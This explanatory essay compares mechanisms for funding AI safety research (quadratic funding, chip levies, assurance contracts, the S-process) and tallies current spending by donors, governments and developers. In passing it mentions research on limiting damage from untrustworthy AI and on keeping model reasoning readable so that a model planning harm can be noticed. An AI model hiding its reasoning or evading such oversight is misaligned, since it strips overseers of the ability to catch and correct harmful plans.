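The square makes each donor behave as if they cared about everyone's benefit. Write *F* for the project's funding, *c* for one person's gift, *S* for the sum of everybody's square roots, and *v* for what one more dollar of research is worth to that person. Since *F* = *S*², a small increase in the gift raises the funding by *S*/√*c* times as much. With nine gifts of $1, this is 9, so an extra cent from one donor brings the project nine cents. The donor keeps giving until the last dollar brings them exactly a dollar's worth of benefit:

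*v* × *S*/√*c* = 1, so *v* = √*c*/*S*

Now add this up over all the donors. The square roots add up to *S*, so the right-hand side comes to 1:

*v*(donor 1) + *v*(donor 2) + … = 1

This is Samuelson's condition for the efficient level of funding, because a dollar of research costs a dollar. The tax office doesn't have to ask people what the research is worth to them, since their gifts show it.

Suppose that the seven people with equal incomes who put the risk between 0% and 10% each pay the same tax to fund the subsidy, and that they ignore how their own gifts affect the tax.

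| | Most worried person pays | Second most worried pays | Person who sees no risk pays | Total, % of one income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 6.2% |
| Quadratic funding | 11.5% | 4.9% | 2.2% | 27.3% |
| Averaged beliefs | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 28.7% |

Quadratic funding raises almost as much money as averaging people's beliefs about the risk would, and it charges the person who sees no risk about half as much. That person still pays more than twice what they would have paid under the vote.

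The advantage for objectors disappears in a large country. As the population grows with the same mix of views, each person's gift shrinks and the tax covers more of the total, until everybody pays about 4.1%, including those who see no risk. In a country of 340 million, the most worried people would each give about a hundredth of a cent for the sake of their own safety. Buterin and colleagues recognise that when a good has wide support, the gifts mainly reveal preferences, and that an equal tax may then be a problem if some people benefit much more than others. People who did think about their tax bill would also give less, so the total would fall short.

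### False identities, friends and objectors

Quadratic funding is easy to cheat. A donor who gives $1 under each of nine invented names turns $9 into $81, and if the donor secretly controls the project, the profit is $72. A fund with a limited budget can pay only part of the subsidy, which reduces the reward for cheating but doesn't remove it. If it pays a tenth, the same nine gifts bring the project $16.20, and a person posing as 20 people would turn $20 into $58. Buterin and colleagues calculate that this person would only double their money, because they leave out the part of the gifts that the project also keeps. They conclude that the scheme can't work without reliable checks on identity.

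Real people can also cheat together. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, the fund pays a tenth of the full amount, and the group splits the proceeds. Each member gets back about $10,000. But any member can gain about $800 by secretly giving nothing, so the scheme will tend to fail unless members can watch each other.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that the rule spends too much on a project when its donors care about each other, even if they have no secret agreement, because it counts some of the same benefits twice. In their example, one project helps two people and another helps only one, who has many sympathisers donating on that person's behalf. As the number of sympathisers grows, the second project receives nearly the whole subsidy.

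Miller and colleagues also studied Gitcoin, a platform that has used quadratic funding to pay for open-source software. Six of the eight volunteers interviewed, who had helped run its funding rounds, said the rule gave too much to the most popular projects, and many called it a "popularity contest". Donors had no time to read every proposal, so they gave to projects they already knew. Gitcoin now mostly uses a version that accounts for connections between donors. Miller and colleagues designed that version themselves, and eight interviews are a small sample, but the volunteers' complaint matches the theory.

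This problem seems serious for AI safety research. Nobody would bother to give a hundredth of a cent, so those who gave would mostly be acting out of concern for others or loyalty to a group. The safety community is small and close-knit, so a well-liked laboratory could collect a dollar from each of several hundred acquaintances. The subsidy would then reward its popularity as well as the value of its work.

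The basic rule gives people no way to oppose a project. If the third study would delay a treatment that Ana needs, she can only give nothing, which has the same effect as not caring. Buterin and colleagues consider letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. If nine people gave $1 for a study and three gave $1 against it, the study would get (9 − 3)² = $36 instead of $81. In theory this restores the efficient level of funding, because it counts harms as well as benefits. It would let honest donors act against frauds, but it would also let people defund unpopular ideas, and Buterin and colleagues leave open whether to allow it. A working version would need to give a project nothing when opposition outweighs support, because squaring the negative total would otherwise give a study with three supporters and nine opponents $36 as well.

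### Levies on developers and chips

Governments can fund a subsidy without taxing everyone equally. Jones ends his paper on AI risk by asking whether they should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run most advanced AI, and spend the revenue on safety research, but he does not work out how. A 1% levy on Anthropic's computing costs, for example, would have raised about $90 million in the first half of 2026.

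A levy on chips, like funding by developers, costs very little to people who rarely use AI. It also makes training new models a bit more expensive, which would please people who want AI to slow down but not those waiting for a cure that AI might help find. But taxing chips is a crude way to tax danger. A hospital that uses AI to read scans would pay the same rate as a company testing a model that could help make pathogens. Developers might also move their computing to a country without the levy.

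*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a levy that would settle both who pays for safety research and who chooses it. Every developer that trains a model above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk of a disaster too large for any insurer to cover. The government would spend some of the fees on safety research through quadratic funding. Developers would donate to the projects they found most useful, and the government would top up their donations with public money.

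The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers. A developer would want to understate the danger to lower its fee, so Trout suggests leaving out its answers when the government calculates that fee. The survey would also pay for informative answers, rewarding those that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Honest answers earn the most if respondents expect most others to be honest, so most respondents would be independent experts with nothing to gain from a low estimate.

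Developers know which safety problems they face, and lower fees would give them a reason to solve those problems. But there are few of them, which makes collusion easy. Suppose five developers each have a favourite project and $5 million to give. If each pays only for its own favourite, the five projects get $25 million between them, with no subsidy. If each gives $1 million to every project, each project gets:

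(5 × √$1 million)² = $25 million

The total is then $125 million from the same gifts, and no developer has to judge the other projects. Trout acknowledges that the scheme would need more testing and protection against collusion and fraud.

The public would have little influence over the research because developers would choose the projects. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated would still pay through higher AI prices, and someone who thinks interpretability research mostly helps developers build stronger models could not vote against it. Citizens could affect which disasters raise the fees, since the government would choose the survey questions.

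### Paying people to sign

Another approach tries to get people to pay for a public good without any tax. In an ordinary crowdfunding campaign, donors get their money back if the campaign misses its target, so they needn't fear wasting it on a failed project. But people may still not bother to pledge if they expect the campaign to fail. The economist Alex Tabarrok, in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998), adds a bonus for people who pledge to a campaign that fails. He shows that pledging can then be the best choice whatever other people do.

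Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) explains the idea with a good that costs $800 and is worth $100 to each of ten people. An entrepreneur promises to supply it if all ten agree to pay $80 each. Suppose that if anyone refuses, each person who signed pays nothing and gets $5.

| | All the others sign | Somebody else refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | $100 − $80 = $20 | $5 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 |

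Signing is better in both columns, so everybody signs, the project goes ahead and the entrepreneur never pays the bonus. Nobody can free-ride, because a single refusal stops the project. If the contract needed only nine signatures, a person who expected the other nine to sign could refuse and get the $100 benefit without paying.

The same Cato Unbound essay cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which these contracts increased the supply of public goods. But the contract is much harder to write when people want different amounts. Equal payments of $30 would fail for the third study, because it is worth less than that to Ana and Ben. The Lindahl prices would work, but they would be no easier for the entrepreneur to discover than for a tax office.

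Tabarrok also considers people whose valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If we ignore the cost of the good, the entrepreneur's most profitable contract in a large group requires about half the people to sign, and it succeeds only about half the time. According to *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, such contracts are unlikely to raise large sums, because it is hard to find many people who definitely value the good above some minimum. AI safety research looks like a difficult case, since many people think the danger is close to zero.

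Another weakness, according to Buterin and colleagues, is that the contract depends on the good being worthless until it is fully funded. It might therefore have suited the B612 Foundation's space telescope, but it doesn't suit a programme of safety studies, where donors can hold back without losing the whole programme.

Anyone who refuses to sign pays nothing, which protects people who merely think the research is useless. If the contract requires Ana's signature, she can also stop a study that would harm her by refusing, and she loses only the bonus. But an entrepreneur who knew she objected would leave her out of the contract. Tabarrok's model assumes that nobody values the good at less than zero, so it doesn't cover people like her.

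### Letting evaluators disagree

The S-process, short for "simulation process", lets people with different views allocate a shared fund without first agreeing on what to support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses it to recommend grants of private money, mostly from the investor Jaan Tallinn. A government could use the same method to allocate public money.

Each evaluator, called a "recommender", states how much good each further dollar to each applicant would do. The first $100,000 might let a new interpretability group hire a researcher, while the tenth $100,000 might add little. Tallinn likewise states how much he values giving each recommender more money to direct. As *Introducing Lightcone Commons* summarizes it, everyone then takes turns giving to whichever applicant they still value most. The recommenders discuss the applications and can revise their figures, but they don't have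 to agree.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had twelve recommenders in three groups, called Main, Freedom and Fairness, and created an artificial recommender by averaging their figures. The results show how much the recommenders disagree. The table gives three of the recommendations published in the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

| Organisation | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Average |
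|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |

A vote among the three groups might have rejected all of these grants or cut them to very little, but under the S-process one enthusiastic group is enough to fund a grant. A group that gave zero didn't necessarily think the work was bad, because an applicant that has already received plenty from others has less use for another dollar.

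The fund also promises some of its money to match other people's gifts, paying, for example, one or three dollars for each dollar they give. Of the $1.6 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, almost $1.4 million was matching money. Matching lets outside donors test the recommenders' judgement, since the institute can't collect this money unless somebody else also thinks it deserves support.

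In 2026 a new platform, Lightcone Commons, opened the method to many funders at once. According to its announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, funders can rank projects, evaluators they trust, or both. They see almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. The platform plans to run a round every three months, with its first recommendations due by 22 October 2026. Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, which pays them for their work but also gives them a reason to recommend that funders spend their money.

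Funders who want the same project split the funding they agree on in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and a second would give up to $150,000. If their budgets are equal, each pays $50,000 of the first $100,000, and the second pays the remaining $50,000. If the second funder's budget is three times as large, the first pays $25,000 and the second pays $125,000.

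This rule divides costs fairly among honest funders, but it doesn't stop free-riding. If the less keen funder claims not to want the project at all, the other pays the full $150,000 and the project still gets all its money. Everyone has to approve the final list, and anyone can change their figures when somebody else does, so the others may notice the false claim and object. That could work among a dozen funders who expect to meet again in three months, but it would be much less effective among millions of taxpayers.

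A state could also give each citizen control of an equal share of a safety budget and let them choose an evaluator to distribute it. Buterin and colleagues argue that when giving is compulsory and people can choose from enough causes, they will pick whatever comes closest to getting their money back. A person who sees no danger in AI might choose an evaluator who funds "safety" research that mainly makes chatbots more useful. A narrower list of evaluators would prevent this, but whoever wrote the list would decide what counts as safety.

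Funders using Lightcone Commons don't have to pay for research they dislike, but they can't block each other's grants. The announcement presents this as an advantage because people who disagree strongly can still share the cost of projects they all want. But the arrangement would let the most optimistic funder pay for the guide to weak points in AI safeguards.

### When governments, companies and foundations pay together

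Some grant programmes, such as the UK-led Alignment Project, combine money from governments, companies and foundations. Who benefits from such a programme depends on how the partners make decisions. In a hypothetical programme, a government pays $60 million, a developer $30 million and a foundation $10 million.

The partners could pool the money and let a panel choose the projects. Their influence over the panel would then matter more than their shares of the cost. The foundation would pay only 10%, but it might have more say than that if its staff know the researchers best. The developer might try to block a study that could delay its next model, even though taxpayers provide most of the money. The government could reduce this risk by appointing most of the panel and barring members from voting on research that affects their employers.

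Alternatively, each partner could choose from a shared list of applications, as on Lightcone Commons. The developer could not then stop the government from funding a test the developer disliked. But the developer could spend its $30 million on research it might have paid for anyway to improve its own products, and leave the rest to taxpayers. The programme would then look larger without adding much new research.

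Under either arrangement, a taxpayer who objects still pays part of the government's $60 million. The government could give a seat on the panel to somebody who thinks the danger is small or worries about delaying medical advances. That person could question weak applications and point out harms the others had missed, but would lose most votes. The objector's main protection is still being able to vote for a government that would spend less, which doesn't affect the $40 million from the other partners.

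## Who pays for AI safety research now

Nobody publishes a complete account of who pays for AI safety research. Donors list some of their grants, governments announce budgets that run for several years, and AI developers reveal very little. The table below separates pledges, which are promises to give; budgets, which governments or funds plan to spend; grants, which recipients have received but may take years to use; and spending, which has already paid for staff, computers or other costs.

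Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Longview Philanthropy advises rich donors and runs its own funds. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit. Schmidt Sciences is the research foundation of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. Among the public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test new models, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for research at American universities. ARIA is the British agency that also funds the geoengineering experiments.

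| Source | Period | Amount | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $28 million or about $50 million | Granted | Technical safety, on two different counts |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $40 million | Pledged | One call for technical safety proposals |
| Longview | 2025 | Over $60 million | Granted, partly by donors it advises | Reducing AI risk by any means |
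| Longview | January–June 2026 | About $177 million | Granted, partly by donors it advises | Reducing AI risk by any means |
| OpenAI Foundation | To mid-2026 | $130 million | Granted | Not only safety research |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2026 | $1 billion | Pledged | All its causes, including medicine |
| Macroscopic | 2026 | Up to $100 million | Pledged | Several causes, including AI misuse and animal welfare |
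| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $35 million | Granted | Mostly extinction risk from AI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $20–40 million | Budgeted | Mostly extinction risk from AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | $10 million | Granted | Science of AI safety |
| UK AI Security Institute | Each year | £50 million ($63 million) | Budgeted | Tests, its own research and grants |
| ARIA | Whole programme | £59 million ($74 million) | Budgeted | Its Safeguarded AI programme |
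| US CAISI | 2024 | $10 million | Budgeted | Tests and standards |
| US NSF | 2023–24 | $20 million | Granted | University research |
| Canada | Five years | C$50 million ($37 million) | Budgeted | National safety institute |
| Australia | Four years | A$30 million ($20 million) | Budgeted | National safety institute |
| EU AI Office | 2024–25 | €9 million ($10 million) | Budgeted | Tests of models |
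| AI Safety Fund, set up by developers | 2024–25 | $9 million | Granted | Tests for biological, cyber and other dangers |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | $180–350 million | Spent (rough estimate) | Computing power for safety |
| OpenAI | 2023–27 | 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023 | Pledged | Control of superintelligence |

Coefficient Giving doesn't publish a yearly total for AI. It gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025, and according to a mid-2026 survey of funders, its giving to AI safety is expected to more than double this year.

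The Longview figure for 2026, $177 million, is the difference between two readings of the running total on its website, which stood at $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. The first reading looks too low, because Longview directed over $60 million in 2025 and somewhat less than half of that in 2024, which leaves very little for the six years before. If Longview had not kept the page up to date, some of the $177 million was directed before 2026.

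### Why the totals differ

Adding up the table would give a meaningless number, because the rows cover different periods and different things. Canada's C$50 million comes to about $7 million a year. Macroscopic's $100 million is for one year, but some of it will go to animals.

Estimates of total spending on AI safety depend on what counts as safety. Toby Ord put 2020 spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million. Another estimate, of $40 million for 2019, covered only money from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. University contributions are even harder to estimate, and one yearly estimate runs from $220,000 to $64 million. The low figure includes only academics connected with effective altruism, while the high one also includes others who work on related problems, such as making models more reliable.

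Public institutes' spending on research is also hard to count, because they test models as well as fund research. Developing a new way to detect a dangerous ability is safety research, but running the same test on every model a company releases is closer to routine inspection. The budgets for Canada's and Australia's institutes don't separate the two, so counting them in full as research overstates what governments pay for it.

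Some funders also distribute money they received from other funders. The NSF's $20 million includes $5 million from Open Philanthropy, so adding up what each funder announced counts that $5 million twice. In 2022, Open Philanthropy also provided about 40% of the money in the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individual researchers.

Money for AI safety research can pass through several funders before it reaches a laboratory. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the nonprofit laboratory FAR.AI names five principal supporters for the commitments it received in 2025: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found that centre. A dollar from Moskovitz could therefore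 appear in the accounts of Coefficient Giving, the centre and FAR.AI. FAR.AI will use the $30 million for workshops, fellowships and policy work as well as research.

### What developers spend

The largest gap in the accounts is what developers spend on their own safety research. One estimate, from about 2023, was about $32 million a year for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture. It came from multiplying the likely size of their safety teams, between 25 and 95 people in all, by the cost of employing each person. The estimate left out most computing costs, which are now far larger than salaries.

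According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic's draft stock-market filing did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research, and warned that the returns on it were unclear. Anthropic did report in a blog post that safety got 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in a sample week in July 2026. Safety's share was 12% in the part of that work that AI systems drive themselves.

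The 6% allows a rough estimate. Anthropic spent about $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026 on computing for training, research and its own use of Claude. If all of that was research and development, and the July week was typical, safety's share was:

6% × $5.9 billion ≈ $350 million

If only half of it was research and development, the figure falls to about $180 million. Either amount covers only six months of computing, yet is larger than anything a single donor is known to have given to AI safety in a full year before 2026. But Anthropic decides what counts as safety, and a single week chosen by the company is weak evidence. Some of the work may also pay for itself, such as making Claude more reliable for customers.

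In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known pledge of computing power, promising 20% of what it had secured to date, over four years, to a team working on how to control superintelligence. This was a fixed amount, so it would be only 2% of the company's supply if that supply grew tenfold. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders left. There is no public record of how much of the computing power the team received.

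In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called on companies to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% is less than a fifth of that, though it is a share of computing power, which isn't quite the same as a share of a budget. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points to a practical difficulty with any such rule. A cloud provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, but it can't easily tell whether the training is for safety or capability.

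### Whether governments overtook donors

According to a dataset published in July 2026, government funding for AI safety research overtook philanthropic funding around 2023. The dataset lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of organisations, publications and grants, each with a date, a subject and a source. Its funding figures come from 79 entries totalling $764 million.

| Type of funder | Amount | Largest entries |
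|---|---|---|
| Donors | $415 million | Open Philanthropy $177 million, Survival and Flourishing Fund $144 million |
| Governments | $339 million | UK AI Security Institute $159 million, ARIA $74 million |
| Developers' joint fund | $9 million | AI Safety Fund $9 million |

Over the whole period, donors as a group are still ahead of governments, though governments together have passed Open Philanthropy, the largest donor. Governments lead in new funding, accounting for more than half of what the dataset records since the start of 2022. Nearly all of their entries date from 2023 or later.

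This result depends a good deal on the author's decision to count only individual grants and exclude the yearly totals that donors publish, to avoid counting a dollar twice. Open Philanthropy's yearly totals come to about $304 million up to 2024, compared with $177 million in the dataset. Using the yearly totals instead would raise the donors' sum to about $543 million and lower the governments' share from 44% to 38%. This correction is rough because the two series don't cover exactly the same grants.

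Some individual grants are missing too. The dataset lists only $1.04 million for interpretability, but Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI alone $2.6 million for it in November 2023.

The government entries, however, are mostly multi-year budgets, which the author counted in full. The result for 2023 depends almost entirely on one of them. That April, the British government announced £100 million (about $125 million) for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. With $10 million from the NSF, public money for the year comes to $135 million. Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave about $93 million. But if the taskforce's money was meant to last two years, the public figure for 2023 drops to about $73 million, which is less than the three donors gave.

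Donors have also increased their giving since then. The mid-2026 survey, whose author warns that many of its numbers are best guesses, found that Macroscopic expected to give more than three times as much as in 2025 and that Longview had apparently already tripled its giving. If ARIA and the UK-led Alignment Project each spent their entire budgets in 2026, and the British, Canadian, Australian, American and European bodies in the table spent a year's money, governments would spend about $200 million in total. Longview's half-year figure alone nearly matches that, and Coefficient Giving, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund could easily add more than $100 million.

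Donors probably pay more than governments in 2026, and may always have paid at least as much, but this is far from certain. If Longview gives only as much in 2026 as it did in 2025, the two pay roughly the same amount. Some of the public budgets date from 2024 and may have grown since, and more of the donors' money than the governments' goes to politics, training and events.

### Donors first, states later

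Weisbrod expected donors to fund a public good before the state does, and this is what happened with AI safety. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, in 2015. Open Philanthropy gave $1.2 million for technical safety research that year and $43 million in 2017, including $30 million to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit and is now one of the largest developers. By 2021 Open Philanthropy was giving almost $82 million a year. Large public programmes began only in 2023.

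The timing of state funding also fits Weisbrod's explanation better than Salamon and Toepler's view that donors act first because governments are slow to start anything. Britain had spent little on the subject for eight years, but it announced its £100 million about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Slow procedure therefore doesn't explain the earlier delay. The government acted once more people took advanced AI seriously, although ministers and officials may have changed their minds before the median voter did.

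The order in which funders entered the field again depends on the definition of safety research. Governments had long paid university computer scientists to study why programs fail, and if that counts, governments were the first funders.

Donors gave more after 2023, and nothing in the record suggests that the new public institutes drove them away. Public money may still have crowded out some gifts. More capable models gave both donors and governments a reason to spend, and donors might have given even more without the public programmes. But the institutes mostly test models, while donors mostly support independent groups, so public money and gifts may not be close substitutes.

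### A few rich donors

A handful of people supply most of the philanthropic money. In the dataset, Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, account for 77% of the donors' total. The number of funds makes the field look more varied than it is. For example, Lightcone Commons, the platform that began this year, got its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund.

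The mid-2026 survey also found that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been involved for years. Millions of people have started to use and worry about AI since 2022, but few new large donors have appeared so far. This looks like the example of the seven people, in which only the most worried person pays.

The collapse of FTX in 2022 showed the danger of depending on a few donors. The cryptocurrency exchange, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, set up a charity called the Future Fund that February. By August the fund had given AI safety projects between $19 million and $32 million, depending on how one counts. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $18 million that whole year, so FTX had become one of the largest donors within six months. FTX went bankrupt in November. Many recipients of gifts made after 11 August had to return the money, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried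 to 25 years in prison for fraud.

An AI safety lab's funding can change suddenly. Redwood Research, which studies how to limit the damage an untrustworthy AI could do, received $6.6 million from FTX and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The grants on record for 2023 total $5.3 million, all from Open Philanthropy. The loss of FTX's money explains only part of the fall, since Open Philanthropy also halved its grant.

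The field as a whole recovered quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $42 million in 2023, which was $24 million more than in 2022 and about as much as FTX had provided. Having Tallinn as a second rich donor helped a great deal, but researchers could hardly have counted on him to make up the loss.

### New governments, new names

Government funding has been less likely to disappear, but elections can change its purpose. In February 2025, Britain's Labour government, which had taken office seven months earlier, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the United States, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Later that year, his administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

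In Britain, the institute's work has changed less than its new name suggests, and research on loss of control continues under the heading of security. The institute now puts a lot of effort into studying cyberattacks, and in April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. But it also backs the Alignment Project, and in July 2025 it signed a joint paper with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can notice when a model plans something harmful.

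The American change is harder to reconcile with the idea that public programmes follow the median voter, because polls find majorities in both parties for mandatory safety standards. But Americans were choosing a president on many questions, and few can have based their vote on the mission of an institute with a $10 million budget.

Private organisations have been no steadier. OpenAI disbanded its superintelligence team less than a year after announcing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest research groups, turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. The Long-Term Future Fund was looking for new leaders in April 2026 and had not published a list of grants for two years. A researcher who wants steady money for a decade can't rely on any one of the three sources.

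### Gifts from people at AI companies

The next large donors may be people who work at AI companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 by selling shares to the public at $83 each, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, as KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports. The other figures in the table come from UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which repeats estimates from the technology site TechCrunch.

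| Promise | Approximate value | Who chooses the causes |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' gifts | $112 billion | The founders |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $80 billion | The fund |
| Staff gifts | $23 billion | Staff |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53 billion | Staff |

Anthropic matches its employees' pledges to charity, adding three dollars per dollar for longer-serving staff and one for newer staff. This mixes developer and donor funding, since the company gives up the matching shares but employees decide where they go. As thezvi explains, a special class of shares also gives employees votes on certain company matters, almost entirely in proportion to what they have pledged.

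None of these figures measures funding for safety research. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Charities that send cash to poor households or study the welfare of wild animals are also preparing for gifts. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that AI safety will be among the main beneficiaries. Even 1% of the money in the last three rows, spread over ten years, would provide about $156 million a year for safety research, and 10% would provide about $1.6 billion a year.

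The money will take time to arrive, too. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put them into donor-advised funds, which give donors tax relief immediately but may not pay charities until years later. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by KSL, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Employers can also delay gifts. OpenAI let its staff donate shares in November 2025, about 18 months later than they had expected, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

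These gifts would make the field less dependent on two families but more dependent on the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely its stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic, and KSL reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit so as not to profit personally, but the amount the nonprofit can give still depends on Anthropic's share price. If AI shares collapsed, many donors would have less to give at the same time, much as FTX's recipients lost their funding when its customers lost their money. A study that persuaded governments to slow AI down could also reduce what these donors have to give, which gives them a reason to prefer other studies.

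### Compared with spending on capability

Funding for AI safety research is small compared with what a single developer spends on making AI more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts Anthropic's spending on training models in 2025 at $4.1 billion, more than five times everything the dataset records for safety research from all donors and governments since 2005. Anthropic has also signed agreements for computing power, chips and data centres worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, according to a New York Times tally in The Indian Express article *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, though some are conditional and it may pay less.

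The balance is less extreme inside the company. If safety gets 6% of the computing power for research and development, other research gets about 16 times as much.

Investors also pay for some safety work in the hope of a return. By mid-2026 they had put about $268 million into five startups that sell ways to protect or inspect AI models. One of them, Goodfire, raised $50 million for interpretability. Like a developer's fixes to its own product, this work has to earn money from customers, so it adds little to research that no customer will pay for.

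Spending also falls far short of what economists recommend. Shulman and Thornley wanted the US government to spend about $1 billion a year on AI safety and governance. The federal programmes with known 2024 budgets total about $30 million, split equally between the NSF, the institute that became CAISI, and a Defense Department programme on protecting models from deception.

Jones recommends spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is far more than the world spends now, even by a deliberately generous count that includes everything Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation give to any cause, doubles Longview's half-year figure, and assumes that three developers each spend as much on safety as the higher estimate for Anthropic.

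| Source | Generous yearly figure |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, all causes | $1.0 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation, all causes | $1.0 billion |
| Longview, Macroscopic, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons | $0.5 billion |
| Governments | $0.2 billion |
| Three developers | $2.1 billion |
| Total | $4.8 billion |

This is about 1.5% of what Jones recommends for the United States alone, though the comparison is rough because his figure covers more than research. But even the person who puts the risk at 0.01% would want the United States to spend more than $4.8 billion a year under Jones's simple rule, though nothing under his fuller model.
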